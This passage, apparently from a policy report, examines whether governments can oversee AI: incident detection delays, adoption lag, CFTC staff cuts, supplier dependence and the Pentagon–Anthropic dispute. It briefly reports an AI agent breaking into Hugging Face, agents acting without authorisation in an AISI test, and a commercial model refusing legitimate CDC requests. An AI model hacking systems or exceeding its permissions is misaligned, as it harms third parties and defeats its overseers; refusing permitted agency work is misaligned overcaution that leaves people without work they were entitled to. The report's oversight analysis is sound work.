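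No reporting deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. In another OpenAI case, the company did not notice for a week that one of its agents had broken into the technology company Hugging Face, according to people familiar with the investigation quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. By then Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it. To shorten such delays, a law would have to require companies to monitor their agents as they run, and perhaps to search old records at set intervals.

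Government evaluators inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act would provide, could help shorten both delays. They could have read OpenAI's internal record in August and told Australia about a month sooner. They could also have asked in June how the company was monitoring agents without safeguards. They would not have spotted the breach by reading transcripts, since there were billions of runs.

Evaluators with a legal right of access could also see the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. The government would know more, but the public might not, because the evaluators would have to keep commercial secrets. Legislators would need some way to check that the evaluators were doing their job, such as closed committee hearings. Protecting employees who report problems would be another way to get information, and an easy one, given how many people at OpenAI apparently knew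 about the wiki.

Some disclosure already happens under laws unrelated to AI safety. Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about important risks. Five days after METR's report, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed so far.

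### Whether government will fall further behind

Governments know less than the companies and tend to use older AI. Vaintrob, who published a paper with the research group Forethought in April 2025, expects the US government's lag in adopting AI to become a growing gap in capability.

Governments are slow to adopt AI partly because they have long had too few technical staff, complicated purchasing, outdated computers, and little reward for officials who try something new. Vaintrob sees no reason for these problems to go away on their own. AI companies also get the best models first, and competition forces other firms to adopt useful tools or lose business. Firms that adopt early earn profits and experience that make further adoption easier. The evidence on the size of the gap between government and private adoption was indirect. For example, private job listings were four times as likely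 as public ones to involve AI, and that difference was growing.

Vaintrob adds that even a fixed delay produces a growing gap if AI improves faster than linearly. A simple formula helps to test this. Suppose AI capability doubles every d months, and a public body uses AI as good as what the companies used L months ago. Capability doubles L/d times during the lag, so the companies' AI is better by a factor of:

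G = 2^(L/d)

| Lag, L | Doubling time, d | Companies' advantage, G |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 6 months | 8 |
| 18 months | 3 months | 64 |
| 9 months | 3 months | 8 |
| 24 months | 6 months | 16 |

If AI capability doubles at a steady rate and the government stays a fixed time behind the companies, the ratio between their capabilities stays the same. Suppose the companies' AI has a capability of 8 today and the government's has 1, and both double every six months. A year later, the figures are 32 and 4. The difference has grown from 7 to 28, as Vaintrob predicts, but the companies' capability is still 8 times the government's.

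For routine work, the ratio between companies' and officials' productivity is a better guide than how many months the government's AI lags behind the latest. If companies produce four times as much to check and officials can check four times as much, coverage stays the same. The lag matters more for new kinds of problem. If only the latest AI can detect a certain sort of cyberattack, an agency with an 18-month lag can't detect it for 18 months, even if AI progress is steady.

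The companies' advantage grows if progress accelerates or the government's lag lengthens. METR's findings suggest that progress has accelerated, at least at Anthropic. If the doubling time fell from six months to three and the lag stayed at 18 months, the advantage would rise from 8-fold to 64-fold. This would take 18 months, because the government would still be catching up with models from the slower period. The advantage would be 16-fold after six months and 32-fold after a year. To keep it at 8-fold, the government would eventually have to halve its lag to nine months.

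These numbers indicate little more than a direction. The advantage would settle at about 18 if progress sped up by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, and at 512 if it sped up by a factor of 3. Capability also has no agreed unit, and METR's index does not measure doublings. An AI system that is 64 times as capable by some measure won't let its owner do 64 times as much work.

It is harder to tell what is happening to the lag. Office tools have spread quickly in government since Vaintrob wrote, and Japan has started giving its officials agents, so the lag for ordinary tools may be getting shorter. But the lag begins when a company starts using a model internally, which can be months before anyone else can buy it, so an agency that bought every new model on its release day would still be behind. According to Mowshowitz, the acceleration at Anthropic is much easier to see when unreleased models are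 included.

Vaintrob says the gap might not widen if government made AI adoption a top priority or took more control of AI development, or if progress plateaued. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, so a plateau looks unlikely soon. Vaintrob's prediction looks better supported than it did in 2025, mainly because progress has sped up. The case would be weaker if Google's October findings proved more typical of the industry than Anthropic's.

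### Why the extra work may be manageable

Only a few companies can afford to develop the most capable models, so faster progress at the frontier doesn't necessarily mean more companies to watch. METR's assessment shows how much a small team can learn about one of them. It took the equivalent of about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly 0.6 of a staff-year. Repeating it every three months at six companies would take about 14 people. At $300,000 each, they would cost about $4.3 million a year, less than half of the $10 million Congress approved for CAISI.

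That estimate assumes that all six companies would cooperate as much as Anthropic did, and that the government could find 14 people as skilled as METR's staff. It also covers only one kind of risk. Even so, it makes watching frontier developers look much more manageable than the growth in their output suggests. The estimate is far less reassuring for sector regulators, because their workload depends on how many banks, hospitals and employers use AI, and there are many thousands of those.

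AI can also help with the flood of text. Caputo argues that agencies could use it to process masses of claims and comments. The 700,000 comments on the American air-quality rule would take about 23,000 hours to read at two minutes each, or around 14 staff-years. If each comment were 1,000 tokens long and a million tokens cost $5, an AI system could read them all for $3,500. (The comment length and the price are invented.)

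American law makes large numbers of public comments easier to handle, because agencies have to respond to the significant points but don't have to count comments as votes. Software that groups 10,000 versions of one argument therefore saves a great deal of work. It saves much less if someone uses AI to raise 10,000 different technical objections, each of which might be significant. People can also write comments meant to mislead the sorting software, so officials need to check samples of the comments it sets aside.

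Better sorting would help most where one urgent message is hidden among many unimportant ones. A well-designed tool could have sent OpenAI's email to a security analyst at Services Australia within minutes. This would have cut about a day and a half from the 92 days, but even that could matter a great deal if an agent were still inside the system.

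## Staff cuts made in the expectation of AI savings

AI tools add to a public body's capacity only if the body keeps enough people to use them. A finance ministry may prefer to use the productivity gain to cut the body's budget. Ministries set budgets a year or more ahead, so they usually have to guess how large the gain will be.

Suppose the legislature expects AI to raise output per person by 30% at the hypothetical body with 100 staff-years and 1,000 tasks, and cuts its budget by 23% as a result. If the forecast is right, the body still completes 1,000 tasks. If the real gain is 6%, roughly the most that the 26 minutes a day saved in the British Copilot trial could yield, it completes about 815, almost a fifth fewer than before, even though AI has raised output per person.

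Cutting too many staff is harder to correct than cutting too few, which a ministry can fix by cutting again the next year. To reverse excessive cuts, the ministry has to recruit people, wait for them to learn the job, and persuade the legislature to restore money it has already spent on something else.

### Replacing staff and assisting them

Some AI tools take over a whole task, such as sorting incoming email. If that task was someone's entire job, the body can save the salary and lose nothing. Most tools only speed up parts of many jobs, and those savings are much harder to turn into staff cuts. Saving 26 minutes a day for each of 100 officials frees about six staff-years, but it doesn't make any six people unnecessary. If six people leave, the other 94 have to take over all their work, including the hearings and site visits that AI didn't speed up. The body may also lose the only person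 who understood biological risk.

A tool that assists staff can make each of them more valuable. At the detection rates in the EPA's field test, the agency would miss about 40 violators by cancelling 100 average inspections if a model had chosen the sites, compared with 22 if officials had. It would miss fewer by cancelling visits to the lowest-ranked sites, but better targeting is a weak reason to employ fewer inspectors when many violators remain undetected.

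Cutting staff makes more sense when a body's coverage ratio is already 1 and its workload is stable. Such a body has little use for extra productivity, and the money may do more good elsewhere, but few AI overseers are in that position.

### The Commodity Futures Trading Commission

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates American markets in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat. It doesn't oversee AI developers, but its chairman, Michael Selig, has made an unusually clear claim that AI can help a regulator manage with fewer people.

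The CFTC Office of Inspector General's *Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) puts the commission's staff at about 708 full-time equivalents in September 2024 and 556 a year later, a fall of 21.5%. By April 2026 it had fallen to about 543, according to Angie Craig, the senior Democrat on the House Agriculture Committee, who questioned Selig at a hearing that month (transcript in Rev's *CFTC House Hearing*). Selig replied that the commission was running "more efficiently and effectively than ever before", and credited both the administration's "right sizing" and new AI and automation tools. The commission had authorised Microsoft 365 Copilot and was training all its staff to use it. Selig told another member that the commission would police its markets "with whatever staff we have".

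Just to make up for the lost staff, the remaining 543 people would each have to do 30% more than before, about five times the gain that the British trial suggests Copilot could bring. The timing is also a problem for Selig's argument, because most of the staff left in 2025 and the commission was still training people on Copilot in April 2026. Its official inventory of AI uses listed only three, according to FedScoop's *AI helping downsized CFTC run smoother than ever, chairman claims*. In October, Selig said the commission was still building AI to police markets (Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*).

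Meanwhile the workload was growing. FIA's *The facts speak* (2026), an article from the futures industry's trade association, reports that the number of contracts listed for trading had risen by 167% since 2024, largely because of cryptocurrency and prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of events. The number of registered exchanges had risen by 53% in two years, to 23. If the work grows in proportion to the number of exchanges, each remaining official would need to do about twice as much to maintain the same coverage. If it grows in proportion to the number of contracts, each would need to do about three and a half times as much, though many contracts are nearly identical and presumably need little separate review.

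The article's author ran the commission in 2007 with only 437 people, but still considers its request for more money modest. The author argues that although surveillance has become more automated, people still have to analyse the data and decide what to do. This is not a neutral view, because the industry has an interest in quick approvals, but regulated companies don't often ask for a larger regulator.

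Selig's budget request also suggests that AI had not replaced the missing staff. The commission asked for $410 million for fiscal 2027, $45 million more than in 2026, and for 650 staff. Roll Call (2026) describes the staffing request as an increase of 14, but that is measured from a planned level of 636. The commission would need 107 more people to reach 650 from the 543 Craig counted. When a congressman asked why an agency that was working better needed to hire anyone, Selig answered that it was filling posts that former staff had left. As of October, the commission expected to hire about 100 people by the end of the year, according to NPR's *As crypto and prediction markets expand, their regulator shrinks* (2026).

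Congress gave the commission $365 million for 2026, the same as for 2024, although it had fewer staff. The staff cut came from a government-wide drive to shrink the workforce, and the argument about AI came afterwards.

### Why the commission brought fewer cases

The number of new enforcement actions fell much faster than the number of staff. The American fiscal year ends in September.

| Fiscal year | Staff at year end | New enforcement actions |
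|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | 96 |
| 2024 | 708 | 58 |
| 2025 | 556 | 13 |

A letter from five Democratic senators (Office of Senator Durbin, 2026) gives the counts for all three years. Elizabeth Warren's request for a GAO review (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) gives 11 actions, but for the 12 months after the change of administration rather than for the fiscal year. The decline continued into 2026. The law firm Davis Polk counted one new CFTC action between January and April, compared with 57 from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

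Critics also cite the fall in money recovered, from $17.1 billion in 2024 to less than $10 million in 2025 by the senators' count. This comparison is less useful because about three-quarters of the 2024 total came from one case, against the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

Losing staff can explain only part of the fall in cases. If the remaining staff had brought as many cases per person as in 2024, the commission would have started about 46 in fiscal 2025 instead of 13. By this rough measure, the smaller workforce accounts for about a quarter of the decline. The share could be higher, because losing experienced lawyers reduces capacity by more than the drop in headcount. The senators cited reports that the Chicago office had gone from 20 enforcement attorneys to none.

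Policy probably explains most of the rest. Under Caroline Pham, who led the commission for most of 2025, its lawyers had disposed of half of their open matters by May, several hundred in all, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. Pham wanted them to concentrate on fraud and manipulation instead of technical breaches such as poor record-keeping. The commission's current leaders describe this as narrowing enforcement rather than weakening it (GRIP's *CFTC rejects “regulation by enforcement” while touting muscular enforcement plan*). But former enforcement lawyers told NPR that the leadership closed cryptocurrency cases to please the industry and pushed out people who had brought them. One of the lawyers, Joe Konizeski, also said that a staff shortage had led the commission to drop a foreign-exchange fraud case, the kind of case Pham had promised to prioritise.

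A change of government doesn't have to reduce enforcement this much. The commission brought 49 actions in fiscal 2017, the year Donald Trump first took office (Jaeger (2017)). The SEC, which also has new leadership, brought 22% fewer actions in fiscal 2026 than the year before (Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*). It argues that case counts are an incomplete measure of effectiveness. That is fair, since one large fraud case may protect more people than 20 cases about paperwork, but a total of 13 cases, or one in four months, can include few large ones.

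None of this shows that Copilot failed. Enforcement counts are a poor test of AI tools because they depend on which cases an agency decides to bring. The commission could offer a better test by publishing how long its reviews take. The law gives it 180 days to decide most applications, and Selig told the committee that staff now have performance targets for meeting such deadlines. If a staff of 543 met the deadlines more often than a staff of 708 did, without approving weaker applications, the claim would look much stronger. GAO's review of the staff cuts, due to begin in December 2026, may produce some of this evidence.

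### Other American cuts

The CFTC's losses were part of a much larger reduction. Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office, said late in 2025 that about 317,000 people had left the federal government that year and 68,000 had joined. Most of the cuts had nothing to do with AI. The administration offered staff several months' pay to resign, whatever their jobs were, and dismissed probationary employees because that was easiest. Some officials did talk about AI at the time. The head of technology at the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, told staff in February 2025 about an "AI-first strategy", but this was a plan and doesn't show that AI had already taken over anyone's work.

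Several of the agencies that lost staff matter to AI oversight. NIST, which houses the main American AI testing centre, dismissed about 70 probationary employees early in 2025. Probation usually covers the first year or two in a job, so dismissals like these fell heavily on recent recruits, including AI specialists hired under the previous administration. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks from attack, lost about a third of its staff. Its political critics had long objected to its work on election misinformation. By late 2025, its leaders were planning to recruit again because too many important posts were empty.

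Budgets also fell for reasons unrelated to AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against companies that deceive consumers about AI or by using it. Congress gave the FTC $383.6 million for fiscal 2026, about 10% less than in 2025, and the agency has asked Congress to restore the money in 2027.

Some agencies reversed cuts within months. In February 2025 the Food and Drug Administration dismissed reviewers of medical devices, including some who worked on devices that use AI, and began calling many of them back within about a week. Fees from device makers help pay for these reviews, so the dismissals would have saved taxpayers little. In September the General Services Administration asked hundreds of former employees to return. They had been away for about seven months, many of them on paid leave.

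The cuts save money, but little compared with federal spending. Assuming each post in the net loss of 249,000 cost $150,000 a year with benefits, the government saves about $37 billion a year, or roughly half a percent of what it spends. Democratic staff of a Senate subcommittee estimated in a July 2025 report that paying people who had agreed to resign would cost $14.8 billion. The estimate is partisan, and the payroll saving would exceed this one-off cost within months. The estimate also excludes the cost of rehiring and any losses from work left undone. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much of the departed employees' work AI now does.

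### Australia's efficiency dividend

Since 1987, the Australian government has cut most agencies' funding for running costs by a set percentage each year because it expects them to become more productive. This cut, known as the efficiency dividend, has usually been between 1% and 1.5%, with larger one-off cuts in some years. The government can spend the money on other priorities.

Finance officials have a sensible reason for making these cuts in advance. When a private company becomes more efficient, it can lower its prices, which forces its competitors to improve too. A public agency has no competitors, so it may lose a productivity gain to unproductive work, such as longer meetings. If a treasury waited for agencies to report their own savings, they might never do so. A small, predictable cut gives managers a reason to look for savings and lets them decide where to find them.

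The policy works as intended only if productivity grows about as fast as the budget shrinks. Suppose the budget falls by 1% a year after allowing for pay and prices, and output per dollar grows by 0.3%. After ten years, output is:

0.99¹⁰ × 1.003¹⁰ = 0.904 × 1.030 = 0.932

By the end of the decade, the agency does about 7% less work than at the start, even though it has become more efficient every year. To keep its output constant, it would need efficiency gains of about 1% a year. If its workload also grew by 5% a year, its coverage ratio would fall from 1 to 0.57 over the decade, mostly because of the growing workload. The dividend does less damage in any one year than a sudden cut of 20%, but is harder to notice.

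In 2008 the Australian government cut agencies' running costs by 2% on top of the usual 1.25%, and parliament's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit held an inquiry into the effect on small agencies. Its report, *The efficiency dividend and small agencies* (2008), found that small agencies had more difficulty absorbing the cuts than large departments did. A large department can merge offices, buy in bulk or move money between programmes. It also proposes new policies more often, which brings in new money. A court or an audit office has a few duties fixed by law and little scope to add new ones.

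When some costs are fixed, a budget cut falls more heavily on staff. Suppose a testing body has a budget of 20 million, and 8 million of it goes on secure computers, rent and legally required reporting. Ten years of the 1% dividend remove about 1.9 million, or 9.6% of the budget. If the fixed costs can't fall, the whole cut comes out of the 12 million that pays for the testers, reducing it by 16%.

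The committee proposed exempting the first A$50 million of smaller agencies' funding. The government kept the dividend but did not adopt the exemption, and later governments have raised and lowered the rate. An exemption of that size would cover the American AI testing centre's whole $10 million budget and part of AISI's larger one. It would cost a treasury very little because these bodies are small.

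### The savings Britain expects

In January 2025 the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated in its *State of Digital Government Review* that full use of digital technology, including AI, could bring the public sector more than £45 billion a year in savings and productivity gains. That is more than twice the £16 to £20 billion that AI's effect on national productivity might be worth in the official forecast. But the £45 billion covers far more than AI, such as moving paper services online and preventing fraud. It also includes the value of time that staff would save, which doesn't by itself give the finance ministry money to spend.

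The government's firm plans are more modest. In the 2025 Spending Review, departments committed to efficiency gains of nearly £14 billion a year by 2028-29, with AI one of many sources. In March 2025, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced plans to cut departments' administrative budgets by 15% by the end of the decade, saving about £2 billion a year, and said she was confident that the civil service could lose 10,000 jobs.

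Ten thousand jobs are about 2% of the civil service. If AI saved every official 26 minutes a day and managers could reorganise the work perfectly, the government could cut those jobs without losing any output. A 15% cut, however, would require the remaining staff to do about 18% more with each pound. The trials don't support a gain that large from AI office assistants. AI agents might achieve it by 2030, but the government set the target before it had measured what agents could do.

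The cuts to administrative budgets are aimed at work such as human resources, communications and office management, so they may largely spare technical bodies like AISI, which is getting more money. They could still slow AISI's hiring or computer purchases if the staff who handle them leave.

Treasuries could reduce the risk by tying each cut to a measured result. A department might keep its budget for two years while it adopts a tool, measure how much work it completes, and then return half the value of any gain. The treasury would receive the savings later and would have to resist departments that set easy targets, but it would avoid the expense of rehiring staff it had paid to leave.

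### What disappears slowly

An agency can lose institutional memory without any immediate effect on its output. The two former CFTC lawyers named by NPR had worked there for a combined total of about 46 years. Two talented new hires would restore the headcount, but they would not know, as those lawyers did, which arguments had failed in court or which companies had made the same promises before. A new investigator may spend weeks rediscovering this history, or may never know to look for it.

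AI could preserve some of this knowledge. A good search tool can find a 15-year-old memo that nobody remembers, which may reduce the harm when experienced people leave. But it can't retrieve what they never wrote down, such as why colleagues distrusted a particular witness. An agency that plans to rely on such a tool should interview departing staff and organise its files before they go, which is difficult when half a team accepts a resignation offer in the same month.

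The effects of cutting junior posts take even longer to show. Junior officials often do the work that AI does best, such as summarising files and drafting routine letters, so an agency may decide it needs fewer of them. But doing this work is also how they learn to become senior officials. Suppose an agency of 100 hires ten people a year, everyone stays for ten years, and people count as experts after five. It has 50 experts. If it halves its hiring for five years and then returns to normal, it still has 50 experts at the end of those five years, but only 25 five years later. The managers who made the saving may have moved on before anyone notices the shortage. The agency could hire experienced people from outside, but to get AI expertise it would have to compete with AI companies' pay.

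Staff who stay may also lose skills. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

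The study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because the researchers did not randomly assign when each doctor started using it. The patients may have differed, and the centres were much busier afterwards, with 1,382 examinations in all compared with 795 before. Even with AI's help, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. AI normally raises detection in randomised trials, so something besides fading skill had probably changed.

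Spotting growths on a screen is also quite different from judging a company's safety case. Doctors looking for adenomas repeat one visual task many times a day and could quickly form a habit of waiting for the computer's signal. An official who assesses safety cases works more slowly and has to explain the conclusion in writing, which may protect the skill better. But that official gets much less feedback. A missed weakness may not come to light for years, if ever, so neither the official nor a manager would notice the skill fading.

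Overseers are likely to go on needing their skills, because they have to recognise when an AI tool is wrong and carry on working when it is unavailable. Losing those skills could therefore do harm, whereas accountants becoming slower at long division does little, because they no longer need it. Aviation has a similar problem with autopilots, and in 2013 the American aviation regulator advised airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often.

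An agency that oversees AI could do the same and lose little output. If its officials reviewed documents 50% faster with AI, as in the Irish central bank's experiment, but worked without it for a tenth of their hours, they would still review 45% more than before. The unaided reviews would also provide a regular check on the tool's answers. But a manager who has promised the treasury the full 50% gain will find it hard to spare those hours.

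## Reliance on AI suppliers and the independence of overseers

AI overseers often have to buy their tools from the companies they oversee, because those companies make the best tools for reading files and testing models. A bank supervisor, by contrast, can buy its software from companies it doesn't supervise. An overseer that depends on these tools may find it harder to act against their makers, even if nobody behaves badly.

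### How dependence builds up

After two years with one company's model, an agency's staff have written instructions that suit it and connected it to their case files. Careful staff have also compared its answers with those of human reviewers. The agency would have to redo much of this work for a different model, which would make different mistakes. This extra work gives the first supplier an advantage even when a competitor has a better product.

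The supplier also gains power as the tool becomes more useful. Suppose a tool multiplies each official's output by g, and the agency loses it for a fraction t of the year. The share of its yearly output that the agency loses is:

L = t × (1 − 1/g)

If the agency loses the tool for three months, L is 1.4% when g is 1.06, roughly the most that the British Copilot trial could support. It is 8.3% when g is 1.5 and 19% when g is 4. An agency that kept all its staff would fall back to its old level of output during those months, but one that had used the 1.5-fold gain to cut a third of its staff would fall to two-thirds of that level.

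A company that runs a model on its own computers can raise the price, retire an old version or refuse service. Vaintrob warns that AI companies could use their position as suppliers to evade oversight and influence policy, especially where agencies lack experienced staff, can't compare products or can't build their own. There appears to be no public case of an AI company cutting off a regulator to escape enforcement. But officials who know they use a company's tool every day could be influenced by that possibility even if the company never makes a threat.

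Suppliers also shape how a model behaves, which is harder for an agency to monitor. Suppose a regulator's AI tool finds 90% of the serious flaws in other companies' safety reports but only 80% of those in its own maker's reports. The regulator would need about 200 reports with known flaws from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few regulators have nearly that many. The bias could arise by accident, for example if the model had learned its maker's ideas about what counts as adequate safety.

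### The AI Biosecurity Lab's model credits

In October 2026, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to help detect biological threats and develop vaccines and treatments faster. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government will provide £100 million. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support.

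*UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are not giving cash. The lab can spend cash with any supplier, but can presumably spend OpenAI's credits only on OpenAI's services. Credits may also cost a company much less than their face value, because it has already paid to develop the model. If the companies withdrew and the lab had to buy the same services at their stated value, the government would need to triple its contribution.

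The lab needs this kind of help because public versions of AI models refuse many questions about dangerous pathogens, and only the developers can grant biosecurity researchers the special access they need. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had this problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the government and other suppliers to fix the problem.

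The lab is an independent non-profit, not a regulator, and its stated mission does not include policing OpenAI or Anthropic. It also has two competing suppliers, as well as research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that applies AI to biology. The risk of undue influence therefore looks modest. Some risk remains because the lab will help inform the regulation of AI-designed medicines, and ministers might well consult its researchers about biological risks from AI models. The arrangement would be much more troubling at AISI, which tests both companies' models.

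### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a much more direct conflict with a supplier. It was acting as a customer rather than an overseer of AI companies, but the case shows how much control a supplier can keep over a model and how harshly a government can retaliate.

This account comes mostly from the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal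 autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance that AI made possible.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk a few days later.

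The government argues that a military must know its tools will work. It says that elected officials and the law decide what the armed forces may do, and that a company that can limit a weapon system's software has a kind of veto over those decisions. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, recalled its leaders saying that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later confirmed that the company had no objection.

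Anthropic replied that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier and offered to help it switch. The company objected to the government punishing it for refusing. It also presented evidence that it couldn't see the Pentagon's requests to Claude and couldn't change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government did not rebut this evidence.

The Pentagon acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. They reached opposite results.

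| | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the risk | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Sabotage or other manipulation by "any person" |
| Supplier's control | Anthropic can't alter a model after installation | Restrictions built into Claude had stopped government tasks |
| Reason for the exclusion | Retaliation for criticising the government | Refusal of an essential contract term |
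| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority of the D.C. Circuit appeals court accepted that a supplier's influence over a model's behaviour could be a national security risk even if the supplier meant no harm. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law to stop people who deceive and sabotage. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that ordinary licence terms could now make a contractor a security risk.

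The two courts' findings about control are compatible. A company may be unable to access a model on a government computer and still have decided, during training, what that model will refuse to do. The appeals court seems right about the effect of training, and the same would be true of every other developer's models. Banning the company would need much more justification. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

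Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's case database entry, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

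The dispute also gives some evidence of how hard it is to switch suppliers. The Pentagon allowed 180 days for removing Claude from its systems. Several civilian agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, cut off access within days. They had probably built much less around it. This suggests that a regulator can leave a supplier quickly if it uses the product lightly, though light use also means the regulator has gained less from the product.

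A large government is clearly willing to act against its suppliers at times. But it acted here because a company had limited what the government could do with a product, not because of the company's safety practices. An AI regulator that found a fault in a model could not count on the same support from the president. The two commissions gave up Claude on the president's order rather than because of anything in their own work, so an overseer's tools can depend on politicians as well as on suppliers.

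### CAISSI in 2026

The main American AI testing centre was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and CAISI at the start of 2026. In April 2026 the government hired a new director and fired him within days, according to ABC News. Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters reported this, citing what a senior Commerce official told the news site The Information.

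Chris Fall became director of CAISI in April and resigned in July. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, cites an official who said the appointment was interim from the start. The department expected to name a successor within weeks. Instead, Arvind Raman, who already ran NIST, the centre's parent agency, became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. By October the centre had its present name, which reflects President Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". The plan to move three senior officials to the White House came in October, and Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy that same month. In November, two former officials told the Associated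 Press anonymously that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or soften the centre's findings to please AI companies. Others think that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre had not received more money by November, though it was early to judge.

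Britain's experience supports part of the optimistic argument. AISI is in the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister, and its funding has grown. Yet it publishes many of its evaluations, and has published an account of its own agents' unauthorised actions during a test. America's car-safety regulator also publishes its crash-test results, though it belongs to a department run by a political appointee.

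Closeness to politicians is therefore more worrying when CAISSI doesn't publish its reports. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered its findings, but while the reports stay unpublished, outsiders have little chance of noticing if someone does. An informal reporting line makes this worse because it leaves fewer records of who asked for what. The leadership turnover is more ambiguous. Fall's departure may have been routine if the job was always temporary, but dismissing a director within days is harder to explain that way.

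### A stronger executive or stronger public oversight

AI could make government agencies far more capable without making them more accountable. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty needs both a strong state and a society strong enough to control it. A weak state can't protect people from one another or from powerful private groups, but a strong state becomes despotic if society is too weak to control it. The two have to grow together, so a sudden gain for either is dangerous.

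Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier apply this to advanced AI in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025). If citizens and institutions can't keep up with the state's use of AI, officials may be able to watch and control people in ways that used to require too much labour. If companies and private groups adopt AI much faster than the state, the government may lose its ability to enforce the law at all. Bullock, Hammond and Krier therefore want governments to use AI, but to combine automation with human oversight and technical safeguards.

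The balance of power can also shift within a government. Vaintrob notes that the Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts but only a minority of federal spending on information technology. Agencies that use AI well can handle more work and may gradually take on more responsibility, without anyone planning to seize power. Courts, legislatures and auditors then have more decisions to check.

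Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions a year, 2% of them wrong, and reviewers check 100 at random. They find about two of the 20 mistakes. If AI lets the agency make 2,270 decisions at the same error rate, the same reviewers still find about two mistakes, but there are now 45. Auditors can still estimate the error rate about as well from 100 random checks, but the people affected by the other 43 mistakes have no remedy if review was their only route to one.

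AI could also help the reviewers. Vaintrob imagines systems that spot waste or corruption and alert congressional committees, and a small legislative staff may benefit more than a large department from AI that reads quickly. But these systems need access to records, so Congress could have excellent AI tools and still not know what was in CAISI's unpublished reports.

Legislatures and courts may also depend on the executive for their AI tools. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, the executive's purchasing agency, to offer Claude to all three branches of government. Joint purchasing is cheaper and simpler, but it gives the executive some influence over what its own overseers can use. Separate contracts for Congress and the courts would be safer.

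The Pentagon dispute is awkward for anyone who wants a more capable state. Hammond and colleagues worry about powers like domestic surveillance, and here the limit on it came partly from a company's terms of service. The government has a good argument that unelected executives shouldn't set such limits. But if existing law is as outdated as Anthropic believes, "all lawful uses" permits a great deal, and legislators would have to update the law to set a better limit. The courts did review the government's conduct, but the district court's final ruling came six months after the president's order, just before the Pentagon's 180 days ran out.

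### Reducing dependence on suppliers

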